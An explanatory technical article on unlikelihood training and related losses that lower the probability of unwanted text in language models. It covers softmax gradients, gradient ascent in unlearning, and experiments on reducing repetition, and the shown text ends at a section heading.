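# Unlikelihood training and other objectives that lower the probability of unwanted text in language models

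## How language models are trained, and why training does not say what to avoid

Unlikelihood training makes a language model less likely to produce particular text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced it in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. It is one of a family of training losses that lower the probability of chosen text, here called push-down objectives. Researchers have since used such objectives to suppress abusive replies, to rank whole answers against each other and, more recently, to make models forget memorised passages. All of these objectives supply a signal that a given piece of text is bad, which ordinary training lacks.

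### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, use the running example "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is a likely next token and "wasn't" is an unlikely one. The probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary make up the next-token distribution, and they add up to one.

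The network first computes a raw score for each token, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because all four share one denominator, no probability can change alone. If the logit of "the" goes up, the other three words lose probability even though their logits don't change.

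To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it to the context and computes a new distribution for the next position. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. In the textbook example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" after it has 0.77, so "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A single very improbable token makes the whole sequence improbable, so suppressing a sentence does not require lowering the probability of every word in it.

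Decoding means choosing tokens from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial sequences, extends each by every possible token, and retains the extensions with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities; its variants top-k and nucleus sampling first discard the least probable tokens. The decoder matters when judging an objective that lowers a token's probability, because a token with probability 0.05 will almost never appear under greedy decoding but appears about one time in twenty under plain sampling.

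### Likelihood training

Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network. A large model has billions of them. Developers feed the model real text and, at every position, compare its predicted distribution with the token that actually came next. The loss, the number that training is meant to minimize, is −log p of the true next token, averaged over all positions. This is called likelihood, maximum likelihood, or cross-entropy training. At each position the model receives the correct preceding text, never its own earlier output, a practice called teacher forcing.

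Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and a gradient step moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Since log p_i equals z_i minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, the derivative of the loss with respect to each token's logit is the token's predicted probability minus its target, which is 1 for the true token and 0 for every other token. The appendix of *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) has the full derivation.

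Suppose the training passage happens to continue "so long and thanks for *the*". With the toy probabilities above, the loss is −log 0.33, about 1.11. The gradient is −0.67 on the logit of "the", +0.44 on "all", +0.15 on "your" and +0.08 on "that". Moving each logit by one full unit of its gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss, produces these new probabilities:

| Token | Before | After |
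|---|---|---|
| the (true next token) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| all | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In a real network the step moves the parameters, the logits follow, and the change is far smaller.

Perplexity is one of two measures researchers use to track what training has done to a model. If a model assigns probability P to a text of n tokens, its perplexity on that text is P^(−1/n), the inverse of the probability corrected for length. A model that gives every token in a passage a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that passage. Lower is better, but the comparison is only fair between models that split text into tokens the same way.

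Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two models' token probabilities differ in a given context. It is the average log ratio of the two probabilities of each token, weighted by the first model's probabilities: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q). It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it is about 0.13 between the "before" and "after" columns in the table above. People loosely call it a distance, although swapping the two models generally changes the value.

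Welleck and colleagues found that two models with the same perplexity can generate text of very different quality. So if a model's perplexity stays flat after training with an objective that lowers the probability of unwanted text, that is only weak evidence that the model still writes well.

### Why likelihood training singles out nothing as bad

In the worked example, "all" lost more probability than any other word, even though it is the word in the famous phrase, because it was the most probable of the competing words. The same pattern holds in general and follows from the derivative of the softmax, which *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) states as a lemma. When the logit of token j rises, the probability of any other token i changes at the rate −p_i p_j, so each competitor loses probability in proportion to what it has. The loss also lowers each wrong token's logit directly,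 with a gradient equal to that token's probability. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) starts from this fact to design a different loss.

If a model gives probability 0.08 to each of two wrong tokens at the same position, one a harmless synonym of the right word and the other a slur, likelihood training pushes both logits down by the same amount. This is because the loss depends only on the probability of the true token.

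Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, reach the same conclusion through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. They treat the choice of one token as a complete episode and rewrite the likelihood gradient as the gradient of an expected reward. The reward is 1/p for the right token, where p is the probability the model gives it, and 0 for every wrong one, so wrong tokens become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. They then added a penalty, a reward of −0.1 for each wrong token outside the model's top 100. Models pretrained with this penalty on 500 billion tokens reached about the same perplexity as ordinary ones, and generally matched or slightly beat them on benchmarks after a further stage of training. So an explicit penalty can be added to pretraining without obvious harm. But this penalty depends only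 on a token's rank, so it would not apply to a slur ranked fiftieth.

A model that fitted the distribution of human text perfectly might need no negative signal, since anything people rarely write, such as the same sentence repeated forty times, would also be rare in its output. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, accept that likelihood training can reach its optimum given enough data and capacity, but argue for negative examples because real training falls short of those conditions.

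Two features of likelihood training also suggest that the shortfall will show up particularly in generated text. Welleck and colleagues point out that likelihood training raises the probability of the true token without ensuring that it ranks first. Raising the true token from 0.20 to 0.30 lowers the loss, but if a wrong token has 0.35, greedy decoding still picks the wrong one. They add that training optimises only the next token. Teacher forcing supplies real text as context, so training seldom corrects the model in the kind of context it reaches when it falls into a loop while generating.

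The objection has some force for repetition, but none for unwanted text that people do write. Insults and other people's phone numbers are common on the web, and a model that fitted its training text perfectly would produce both as often as they appear in that text. In a 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin describe the word-prediction objective as misaligned with the human need for helpful and harmless models.

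Fine-tuning a model on good answers also does not show it what to avoid, because it uses the same loss as pretraining on better text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts this per-token update with training on human preferences, which works on whole responses and also shows a model which types of response to avoid.

### Three choices in every push-down objective

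Designing an objective that lowers the probability of unwanted text means choosing which tokens or sequences to penalise, what form the penalty takes, and how to preserve the model's other behaviour. Tuan and Wang separate how a method constructs its negative data from how it optimises against that data. How to preserve other behaviour should be considered separately from both, because a penalty that suppresses the unwanted text can still damage the rest of the model.

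The unwanted material can be single tokens or whole sequences. Welleck and colleagues penalise, at each position, the tokens that have already appeared in the context, except the true next token. This requires no human judgement. Other methods target entire replies that people rejected, or that the model generated and a rule flagged. Unlearning methods target passages that somebody wants erased. Whole sequences are harder to penalise because most of the words in a bad reply are acceptable. Tuan and Wang give the example of "I'm doing great today" and "I'm doing great yesterday", where the good and bad sentences differ only in the last word.

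The form of the penalty determines how strongly training lowers the probability of unwanted text, and whether that effect fades once the text has become improbable. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the likelihood loss, giving log p, which has no lower limit, whereas the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), cannot fall below zero.

A method can limit changes to the model's other behaviour by mixing in ordinary likelihood updates on good text. It can also keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, called the reference model, and either measure changes in probability against it or penalise KL divergence from it. Some methods do none of these.

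In *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) started with a trained dialogue model and a list of malicious sentences. For each sentence, a search algorithm looked for an input that would make the model assign the sentence a high probability. As long as such an input existed, they took one gradient step to lower the log-probability of the malicious reply, then one ordinary step on a real exchange from the training data. They gave the ordinary step a weight of 0.1 on one dataset and 1 on two others. In preliminary experiments, the model needed these ordinary steps to keep its original performance.

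Even so, they noticed that words common in the malicious list sometimes received low probability in normal text, especially when the ordinary training steps had a small weight. To counter this side effect, they exempted the end-of-sentence marker and six common words, "you", "i", "me", "are", "to" and "do", from the negative gradient. For the target "i hate you", the negative gradient applied only to "hate". Because a sequence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, lowering the probability of one word can be enough to suppress the whole sentence.

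### The order of events

He and Glass published negative training in March 2019. Welleck and colleagues followed with unlikelihood training in August and placed both methods in a line of work on structured prediction that goes back at least to 2002. From about 2020 to 2022, researchers developed contrastive and ranking losses, which compare good text with bad instead of penalising bad text alone. In May 2022, *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* proposed a loss that compares the true token with chosen negatives and leaves the logits of all other tokens alone. In October 2022, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* introduced gradient ascent for unlearning in language models. It reported that reversing the gradient on target sequences made larger models forget them with little or no loss of general ability. Rafailov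 and colleagues released Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, in May 2023. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, people did not find the data and settings that made it work until about that autumn. In April 2024, *Negative Preference Optimization* dropped the preferred reply from DPO and used the remaining loss (NPO) for unlearning. Researchers were still analysing gradient-based unlearning in October 2026, when *Loss is Not Behavior* appeared.

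## How each kind of penalty changes the next-word probabilities

Gradient ascent and the unlikelihood loss both lower the probability of an unwanted token, but gradient ascent pushes hardest when that probability is already near zero, while the unlikelihood loss pushes hardest when it is near one. This follows from differentiating the two losses through the softmax, and it explains much of why gradient ascent destroys models so much more readily.

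A third kind of penalty, the pairwise contrast, compares the unwanted token with a wanted one. Its loss is log(1 + exp(z_neg − z_pos)), where z_neg and z_pos are the logits of the unwanted and wanted tokens. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* uses this loss, with a sum over several unwanted tokens, to reduce repetition.

### The gradient on the logits

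Call the unwanted token's probability p, and the probability of any other token p_j. By the softmax rule already given, p rises at the rate p(1 − p) with its own logit and falls at the rate p × p_j with any other token's logit. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so the gradient of log p is:

- 1 − p on the unwanted token's logit
- −p_j on the logit of every other token

Gradient ascent uses log p as its loss, where p is the probability of the unwanted token. With a step size of one, a gradient step on the logits lowers the unwanted token's logit by 1 − p and raises every other token's logit by that token's own probability, p_j.

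The gradients of other losses follow from this one. If the loss is some function f of p, the chain rule gives:

gradient of f(p) = f′(p) × gradient of p = p f′(p) × gradient of log p

The factor p f′(p) is the gradient weight, w. For gradient ascent, w is 1. For the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), f′(p) is 1/(1 − p), so w is p/(1 − p). *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) penalises wrong answers to maths problems with a loss that is linear in p, so f(p) is p, up to a constant, and w is p.

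Multiplying the gradient of log p by the unlikelihood weight gives p on the unwanted logit and −p_j × p/(1 − p) on every other logit. Welleck and colleagues derive the same result in their appendix. Gradient ascent, unlikelihood and the linear loss all have gradients that are multiples of the gradient of log p, so they push the logits in the same direction and differ only in how strongly they push.

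The gradient of the contrastive penalty is p_neg/(p_neg + p_pos) on the unwanted token's logit, the negative of that on the wanted token's logit, and zero on all other logits. The unlikelihood gradient would be the same if the vocabulary contained only those two tokens.

### One step on four words

Suppose a model continuing "We visited Rome, Paris and" gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Berlin" 0.3, "Madrid" 0.08 and "Oslo" 0.02. "Paris" is the unwanted token because it repeats an earlier word. The table gives the change in each logit and the new probabilities after one step of size one. The contrast uses "Berlin" as the wanted token.

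| Token | Before | Ascent: logit | Ascent: after | Unlikelihood: logit | Unlikelihood: after | Contrast: logit | Contrast: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (unwanted) | 0.600 | −0.40 | 0.440 | −0.60 | 0.362 | −0.67 | 0.310 |
| Berlin | 0.300 | +0.30 | 0.443 | +0.45 | 0.517 | +0.67 | 0.589 |
| Madrid | 0.080 | +0.08 | 0.095 | +0.12 | 0.099 | 0 | 0.081 |
| Oslo | 0.020 | +0.02 | 0.022 | +0.03 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.020 |

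Gradient ascent is the gentlest of the three penalties here. Both gradient ascent and unlikelihood raise the logit of every other word in proportion to its probability, so "Berlin" gets most of the probability that "Paris" loses. Neither loss contains information about which remaining word is correct, so both would still mostly promote "Berlin" even if the correct word were "Oslo".

The contrast can target the right word, but the softmax limits how much this helps. With "Oslo" as the wanted token, the contrast lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.97 and raises that of "Oslo" by the same amount. After the step, the probability of "Oslo" has risen from 0.02 to 0.08, and that of "Paris" has fallen to 0.35. The probability of "Berlin" has still risen to 0.45, even though its logit did not change, because the softmax denominator shrank.

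Welleck and colleagues add the unlikelihood loss, multiplied by α, to ordinary likelihood training. If the true next word is "Berlin" and the model gives "Paris" a probability p of 0.6, likelihood training alone lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.6. The unlikelihood loss with α = 1 lowers it by another 0.6. Together they lower it by p(1 + α), so α = 1 doubles the reduction from likelihood training.

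Adding the unlikelihood loss can also raise the logits of words that are neither right nor unwanted. Likelihood training lowers the logit of "Madrid" by 0.08, but the unlikelihood loss raises it by 0.12, for a net increase of 0.04. The net change is an increase whenever p is above 1/(1 + α), which is 0.5 when α = 1. The contrastive paper describes this unintended increase as a defect of unlikelihood training, and it was one of the reasons for proposing the contrastive objective.

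### One step when the word is already rare

Now suppose training has cut the probability of "Paris" to 0.001, and the other three words share the rest in the same proportions as before, with 0.749 for "Berlin", 0.200 for "Madrid" and 0.050 for "Oslo". The unlikelihood loss now lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.001, and the contrast with "Berlin" lowers it by 0.0013. Neither changes any probability by more than 0.0003, so both now have almost no effect.

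A gradient ascent step lowers the logit of "Paris" by 0.999 and raises the logits of "Berlin", "Madrid" and "Oslo" by 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The probability of "Paris" falls from 0.001 to 0.0002, which hardly matters. But "Berlin" rises from 0.749 to 0.842, while "Madrid" falls from 0.200 to 0.130 and "Oslo" from 0.050 to 0.028. Almost all of the probability shifts between words that the penalty was not meant to change.

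Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stable Forgetting* that as gradient ascent drives the unwanted token's probability toward zero, the gradient stays at full strength, pushing that token down and one other token up. With further steps, the model gives nearly all the probability to the other token, whether or not it makes sense.

The next table compares the losses that depend only on p, listing each one's gradient weight w and the resulting push on the unwanted token's logit, w(1 − p).

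| p | Ascent: w | Ascent: push | Unlikelihood: w | Unlikelihood: push | Linear in p: w | Linear in p: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Gradient ascent pushes harder than unlikelihood when p is below 0.5, equally hard at 0.5, and less hard above it. The linear loss pushes weakly when p is near 0 or 1, and its push never exceeds 0.25. The weights in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) also shrink, but they depend on how far a probability has moved from the reference model's, not on its absolute value.

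The contrast is not in the table because its push depends on the probabilities of both the unwanted and the wanted token. The push becomes small only when the unwanted token is much less likely than the wanted one. If both have a probability of 0.001, the contrast's push is 0.5, while unlikelihood's is 0.001.

### A thousand steps

The damage a penalty can do depends on how long it keeps lowering the unwanted token's logit. In the simplest case, a model has only two possible next tokens. If the unwanted token has logit z and the other token's logit is fixed at 0, the unwanted token's probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training starts at z = 0, where p is 0.5, and uses a step size of 1. At each step, ascent subtracts 1 − p from z. Unlikelihood subtracts p, and so does the contrast, since the two losses are the same when there are only two tokens.

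| Steps | Ascent: z | Ascent: p | Unlikelihood: z | Unlikelihood: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8.6 | 0.0002 | −2.3 | 0.09 |
| 100 | −98.6 | about 10^(−43) | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | −998.6 | about 10^(−434) | −6.9 | 0.001 |

After the first few steps, gradient ascent lowers the logit by almost exactly one at every step, without limit. By step 10 the token was already rare enough for any practical purpose, and the other 990 steps only lowered the logit further. *Negative Preference Optimization* makes the same calculation for a simple linear classifier and concludes that gradient ascent diverges at linear speed. The paper's objection is to the speed, since some divergence is probably unavoidable when unlearning tries to reverse an optimisation.

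Under unlikelihood, p after many steps is roughly one divided by the number of steps, so it takes about 1,000 steps to reach 0.001 and another 9,000 to reach 0.0001. The logit keeps falling without limit, but after a million steps it would only be at about −13.8. The linear loss also brings the logit to about −6.9 after 1,000 steps. If a token must be very rare, for instance because users will sample from the model millions of times, the fading loss may stop being useful before the token is rare enough.

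The starting probability also matters. If the model begins at p = 0.99, which is closer to the case of a memorised passage, unlikelihood gets the token below 0.5 in six steps. Gradient ascent needs about a hundred, because its first step lowers the logit by only 0.01. Its steps then grow until the logit falls by nearly one each time. The forgetting loss would barely change for a long time, then drop suddenly and keep dropping. This toy example has only one logit, but it suggests that choosing when to stop gradient ascent will be difficult.

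In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a Llama model with about a billion parameters that another method had already trained to forget a set of invented facts, and continued training it with different losses. Within roughly ten steps, gradient ascent raised the loss on the text the model was supposed to keep into the hundreds. If that figure is an average per token, it is far worse than the loss of just under 12 that a model would get by guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary. A per-token loss in the hundreds requires extreme confidence in wrong tokens, which means very large logits.

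Yin and colleagues also call a loss token-saturating if its push on an unwanted token's logit shrinks to zero as the token's probability does. Unlikelihood and the linear loss meet this definition, but ascent does not, because its push is 1 − p, which approaches 1 as p approaches zero.

### Do these losses explode?

Researchers often describe push-down objectives as "unbounded" or say that their gradients "explode". These words may mean that the loss can grow without limit, that the gradient can grow without limit, or that the gradient can stay small but persist, so that the total movement grows without limit. A loss can have any one of these properties without the others.

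The gradient ascent loss falls without limit, and the unlikelihood loss rises without limit as p goes to 1. For both losses, the gradient on any logit is always smaller than 1, so neither gradient explodes at the logits. Stability depends mostly on total movement, which grows quickly and without limit under gradient ascent but only with the logarithm of the number of steps under unlikelihood.

Liu and colleagues present a theorem, titled "Gradient Explosion and Unboundedness", about the loss r log p for a wrong answer. They find that the gradient goes to infinity as p goes to 0, and conclude that training becomes less stable the better a model suppresses an answer. Their derivative with respect to the probability is correct, but training changes the probability only through the logits. The derivative of the probability with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which cancels the 1/p and leaves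 a gradient of 1 − p times the size of the reward. Ascent is still dangerous at low p, as they observe, but the reason is that this gradient doesn't fade as p falls. Their replacement loss helps because its gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, claim the opposite about unlikelihood, that its gradient explodes as p goes to 1. They fine-tune models on correct solutions to maths problems and apply the unlikelihood loss to wrong solutions that the model was confident in. In their appendix, they correctly derive a gradient of p on the unwanted token's logit. They argue that the problem is the gradient on the other logits, −p_j × p/(1 − p). The factor p/(1 − p) is 99 when p is 0.99, and goes to infinity as p goes to 1. They warn that this can cause catastrophic forgetting,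 and recommend multiplying the unlikelihood loss by a small number such as 0.0001.

The factor does go to infinity, but it multiplies p_j, and p_j has to shrink at the same time. The probabilities add up to one, so no other token can have more than 1 − p. Therefore:

p_j × p/(1 − p) ≤ (1 − p) × p/(1 − p) = p

The gradient on every logit is at most p in size, and the gradients on all the other tokens add up to exactly p in size. In the example, if "Paris" had a probability of 0.99, the other three words would share the remaining 0.01, with probabilities of 0.0075, 0.002 and 0.0005. Multiplying these by 99 gives gradients of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.05 in size. These are about a hundred times what likelihood training would apply to the same tokens if "Paris" were the right answer, as Mu and colleagues say, but those likelihood gradients are close to zero.

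When several negative candidates share a position, the gradient on one of them can turn negative, so that the loss promotes a token it was supposed to suppress. By the same inequality, this gradient can't go below −1, although the contrastive paper gives a range that extends to minus infinity.

Mu and colleagues intend a multiplier of 0.0001 to make the unlikelihood updates comparable in size to the likelihood updates, but it is much smaller than that requires. It limits the unlikelihood gradient on any logit to at most 0.0001. Likelihood training gives a gradient of 0.01, a hundred times larger, on the logit of a token that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.99.

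There may still be good reasons for a small multiplier. Mu and colleagues choose the wrong solutions to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model is nearly certain of most of the tokens in them. Many of those tokens, such as equals signs, brackets and "therefore", also belong in a correct solution. Unlikelihood pushes down on each token in proportion to its probability, so it pushes hardest on these tokens.

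In Tuan and Wang's example of a bad sentence, "I'm doing great yesterday", only the last word is wrong. If the model gives "great" a probability of 0.95 and "yesterday" 0.01, the unlikelihood loss lowers the logit of "great" by 0.95 and that of "yesterday" by only 0.01. Gradient ascent at first lowers the logit of the wrong word more, by 0.99 for "yesterday" and 0.05 for "great".

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in the main text of *Negative Self-Distillation* that unlikelihood triggers loss and gradient explosions on highly confident tokens. In the appendix, they correctly derive a logit gradient of p (times a factor that selects which tokens to penalise), which cannot explode because p is at most 1. There they identify the real hazard, a nearly maximal update on punctuation, prepositions and fixed phrases. To prevent it, they pass the loss through a sigmoid, so that the gradient vanishes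 at p = 1 as well as at p = 0.

Rounding can still cause the explosion in practice. The factors 1/(1 − p) and 1 − p cancel exactly on paper, but a program that computes p first and then log(1 − p) works with rounded values. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, there is no number between about 0.996 and 1. A probability of 0.999 therefore rounds to 1, the loss becomes infinite, and the gradient becomes infinity times zero, which evaluates to "not a number". Higher precision makes this rarer. A better fix is to compute log(1 − p) directly from the logits of the other tokens, which avoids the subtraction. Rounding may well have caused some of the explosions people have seen with unlikelihood training, and a smaller multiplier wouldn't prevent those.

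### From logits to shared parameters

The analysis so far covers only the logits at a single position. But the model uses the same parameters in every context, and a small gradient on the logits doesn't guarantee a small change in those parameters or in the model's behaviour in other contexts.

The effect of a penalty on other contexts is easiest to see in the last layer, where a token's logit is the dot product of the token's output vector W, which is the same in every context, and a hidden state h, which summarises the context. If the gradient on the logit is g and the learning rate is η, a step changes W by −ηgh. In another context with hidden state h′, the token's logit then changes by −ηg(h·h′). So a change to a token's logit in one context carries over to every context whose hidden state overlaps with h.

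Return to the two-token model, and suppose it also has to complete "The capital of France is", where "Paris" is the right answer and has a probability of 0.99. Say that the overlap between this context and the list of cities is half as large as the overlap of the list with itself. Then every change to the logit of "Paris" in the list produces half that change here. After 1,000 steps of unlikelihood in the list, the logit of "Paris" as the capital of France has dropped by about 3.5, and its probability is down from 0.99 to 0.76. After 1,000 steps of ascent, the logit has dropped by about 499, and the model will never name the capital of France again. (This assumes that no other training happens in between, which would be careless.)

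The example shows why total movement matters more than the size of any single step, and that a fading push limits the damage without preventing it. He and Glass saw this kind of leakage when common words from their list of malicious replies became improbable in ordinary text.

Below the logits, gradients can grow without limit. Garg and colleagues prove that in a plain feedforward network, if gradient ascent drives the loss to infinity, the logits must grow without limit too. Since large logits need large weights or large inputs in the last layer, the weights go to infinity if the inputs stay bounded. If the inputs don't stay bounded, the gradient on the weights becomes arbitrarily large at some steps, because it is the logit gradient, which doesn't fade, multiplied by the inputs. The paper also shows how the growth can spread back into earlier layers. The gradient explosions reported under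 gradient ascent can therefore be real, but they develop late, and the gradient on each logit never exceeds 1.

Some papers need an extra assumption to extend a bound on the gradient from the logits to the weights. *BLADE* (2026) proposes an unlearning loss with a maximum value and a gradient that drops to exactly zero once the model is uncertain enough. To bound the gradient on the weights as well, the paper assumes that the logits aren't too sensitive to changes in the weights. It describes this assumption as natural under LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only small additional matrices of low rank. But low rank limits the directions in which the weights can change, not how far they can move. Garg and colleagues measured excessive growth in LoRA matrices when they combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The assumption may still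 hold for BLADE in practice, because its gradient drops to zero, unlike that of gradient ascent.

Most people train language models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. As a gradient shrinks, the update steps shrink more slowly, particularly if the penalty is the only loss. Mixing in ordinary training on good text also helps here, because it keeps the running measure from shrinking as much.

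Pei and colleagues provide some evidence that bounding a penalty isn't enough by itself to keep training stable. Their sigmoid version of unlikelihood has a bounded value and gradient, but when they removed the term that kept the model close to its reference model, the model drifted away from it and training collapsed at about step 120.

### Why unlikelihood fails on whole sequences

Although people usually object to whole replies or passages, applying the unlikelihood loss to the probability P of an entire sequence, as −log(1 − P), has almost no effect. The gradient weight is P/(1 − P), which is practically zero for any sequence of normal length. For example, a sequence of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.5 has P = 0.5^100, or about 10^(−30), so the loss would multiply every gradient by about 10^(−30). The computer would round 1 − P to exactly 1, and the gradient would be effectively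 zero.

Even at a probability of 0.9 per token, P for 100 tokens is only 0.00003, so the weight is still tiny. The weight becomes substantial when the model has practically memorised the sequence. At 0.999 per token, P is 0.90 and the weight is 9.5. If one token then falls to 0.01, P drops to 0.009 and the push on all 100 tokens nearly disappears. Anyone who starts the model just after that token can still get the rest of the passage.

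The linear loss has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues define theirs using the probability of the complete response, which is usually close to zero because their models produce responses of up to 4,096 tokens. If their code follows the printed formula, the penalty on wrong answers should have almost no effect. They tested penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and got average accuracies of 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%, all within the variation between runs. They interpret this as a sign of robustness, but an inactive penalty would produce the same pattern. If the code instead applies the loss to each token separately, this explanation doesn't apply.

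Gradient ascent doesn't have this problem, because log P is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and the weight is 1 at any length. This may be part of its appeal for unlearning long passages, despite the drawbacks described above.

A loss whose gradient fades at low probabilities can still be used on sequences if it is applied token by token. Welleck and colleagues do this even in their sequence-level unlikelihood training. They let the model write a continuation, find the tokens that belong to a repeated phrase, and penalise each one at its own position. "Sequence-level" means that the candidates come from a continuation the model generated. The alternative is a loss that depends on the ratio of the sequence's probability to another probability of similar size. Two probabilities near 10^(−30) can have a ratio near 1, so this loss has a usable gradient. DPO and NPO divide by the probability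 that the reference model gives to the same sequence.

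## Stopping a model from repeating itself

To measure how much likelihood-trained models repeat themselves, Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They gave it 50-word prefixes from unseen articles and had it continue each one for 100 words by greedy decoding. One continuation, about a song with lyrics in several languages, became a list of languages and then repeated the word "Portuguese" over and over. Across the test set, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in the continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

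These figures measure the share of 4-grams (runs of four tokens) that repeat an earlier one. "The cat sat on the cat sat on the cat" contains seven 4-grams, and the last three are repeats, so it scores 3/7, or 43%. The average greedy continuation scored about the same.

Welleck and colleagues also looked at the model's single next-word predictions on human text. The word it ranked first had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word. The model therefore overrated earlier words even when it was not continuing its own output, which gave the researchers a reason to add a penalty to ordinary training.

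### Penalising earlier words

In token-level unlikelihood training, the negative candidates at each position are all the words that occur earlier in the passage, except the true next word. If the text is "We visited Rome, Paris and Berlin", the candidates when the model predicts "Berlin" are "We", "visited", "Rome", the comma, "Paris" and "and". If the true next word were "Paris" again, "Paris" would not be a candidate. The loss at each position is the likelihood loss plus α times the sum of the candidates' unlikelihood losses.

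The extra computation is small because the softmax already computes every candidate's probability. The candidate list also tends to contain very common words, which likelihood-trained models overuse. In greedy predictions on held-out text, the baseline model used about 40% fewer distinct words than the human writers.

Token-level training reduced greedy repetition from 44.2% to 28.3%, which is still nearly fifty times the human rate. Its weakness is that, like likelihood training, it uses only human text as context.

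### Penalising the model's own loops

Sequence-level training uses contexts that the model has written itself. Each update works as follows:

1. Take 50-token prefixes from the training text.
2. Let the model continue each prefix for 100 tokens by greedy decoding.
3. Find every token in the continuation that belongs to an n-gram that has already occurred.
4. Apply the unlikelihood loss to each of these tokens at its own position.

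If the model writes "We're going to crash" three times, the loss penalises only the second and third occurrences. Welleck and colleagues trained the model for 1,500 more updates, half using this loss and half the ordinary updates it had been receiving. The original training had run for up to 150,000 updates, so the extra computation was modest even though decoding is slow.

| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Repeated 4-grams, beam search | Perplexity |
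|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Likelihood, then sequence-level | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

The paper's headline figure is a 97% reduction in repetition, but that compares beam search after training with greedy decoding before it. With the same decoder before and after, the reduction is 87% for greedy decoding and almost 98% for beam search. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) replicated the greedy results with three random seeds, finding repetition rates of 44.2% with likelihood training, 28.3% with token-level training and 7.6% with combined training.

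Perplexity rose by about one point with the token-level loss and fell slightly with sequence-level fine-tuning alone. In the experiment on OpenAI's pretrained GPT-2, sequence-level fine-tuning cut greedy repetition from 50.6% to 4.2% and perplexity on Wikipedia text from 20.75 to 18.49. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered perplexity further, to 15.82, but left repetition at 46.0%. The unlikelihood model's perplexity was therefore 2.7 points higher than that of the ordinarily fine-tuned model, and it was lower than the original GPT-2's only because the unlikelihood model was trained on more Wikipedia text.

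The choice of decoder matters at least as much as the loss. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9, the likelihood-trained model repeated only 1.5% of its 4-grams. The unlikelihood models repeated between 0.03% and 0.4%, less than humans do. At a stricter setting of 0.3, the likelihood model repeated 27.3%, and sequence-level training reduced that to 0.3%. Unlikelihood training therefore helps most when the decoder stays close to the most probable tokens.

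One control experiment suggests that the penalty can reduce repetition even when it isn't aimed at repeated text. When Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in each continuation, greedy repetition on the validation set fell from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they penalised repeated n-grams. A likely reason is that the unlikelihood loss pushes each token down in proportion to its probability, and tokens inside a loop have the highest probabilities. Penalising a random 90% of tokens did not reduce greedy repetition, and it halved the number of distinct words the model used.

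### What human judges preferred

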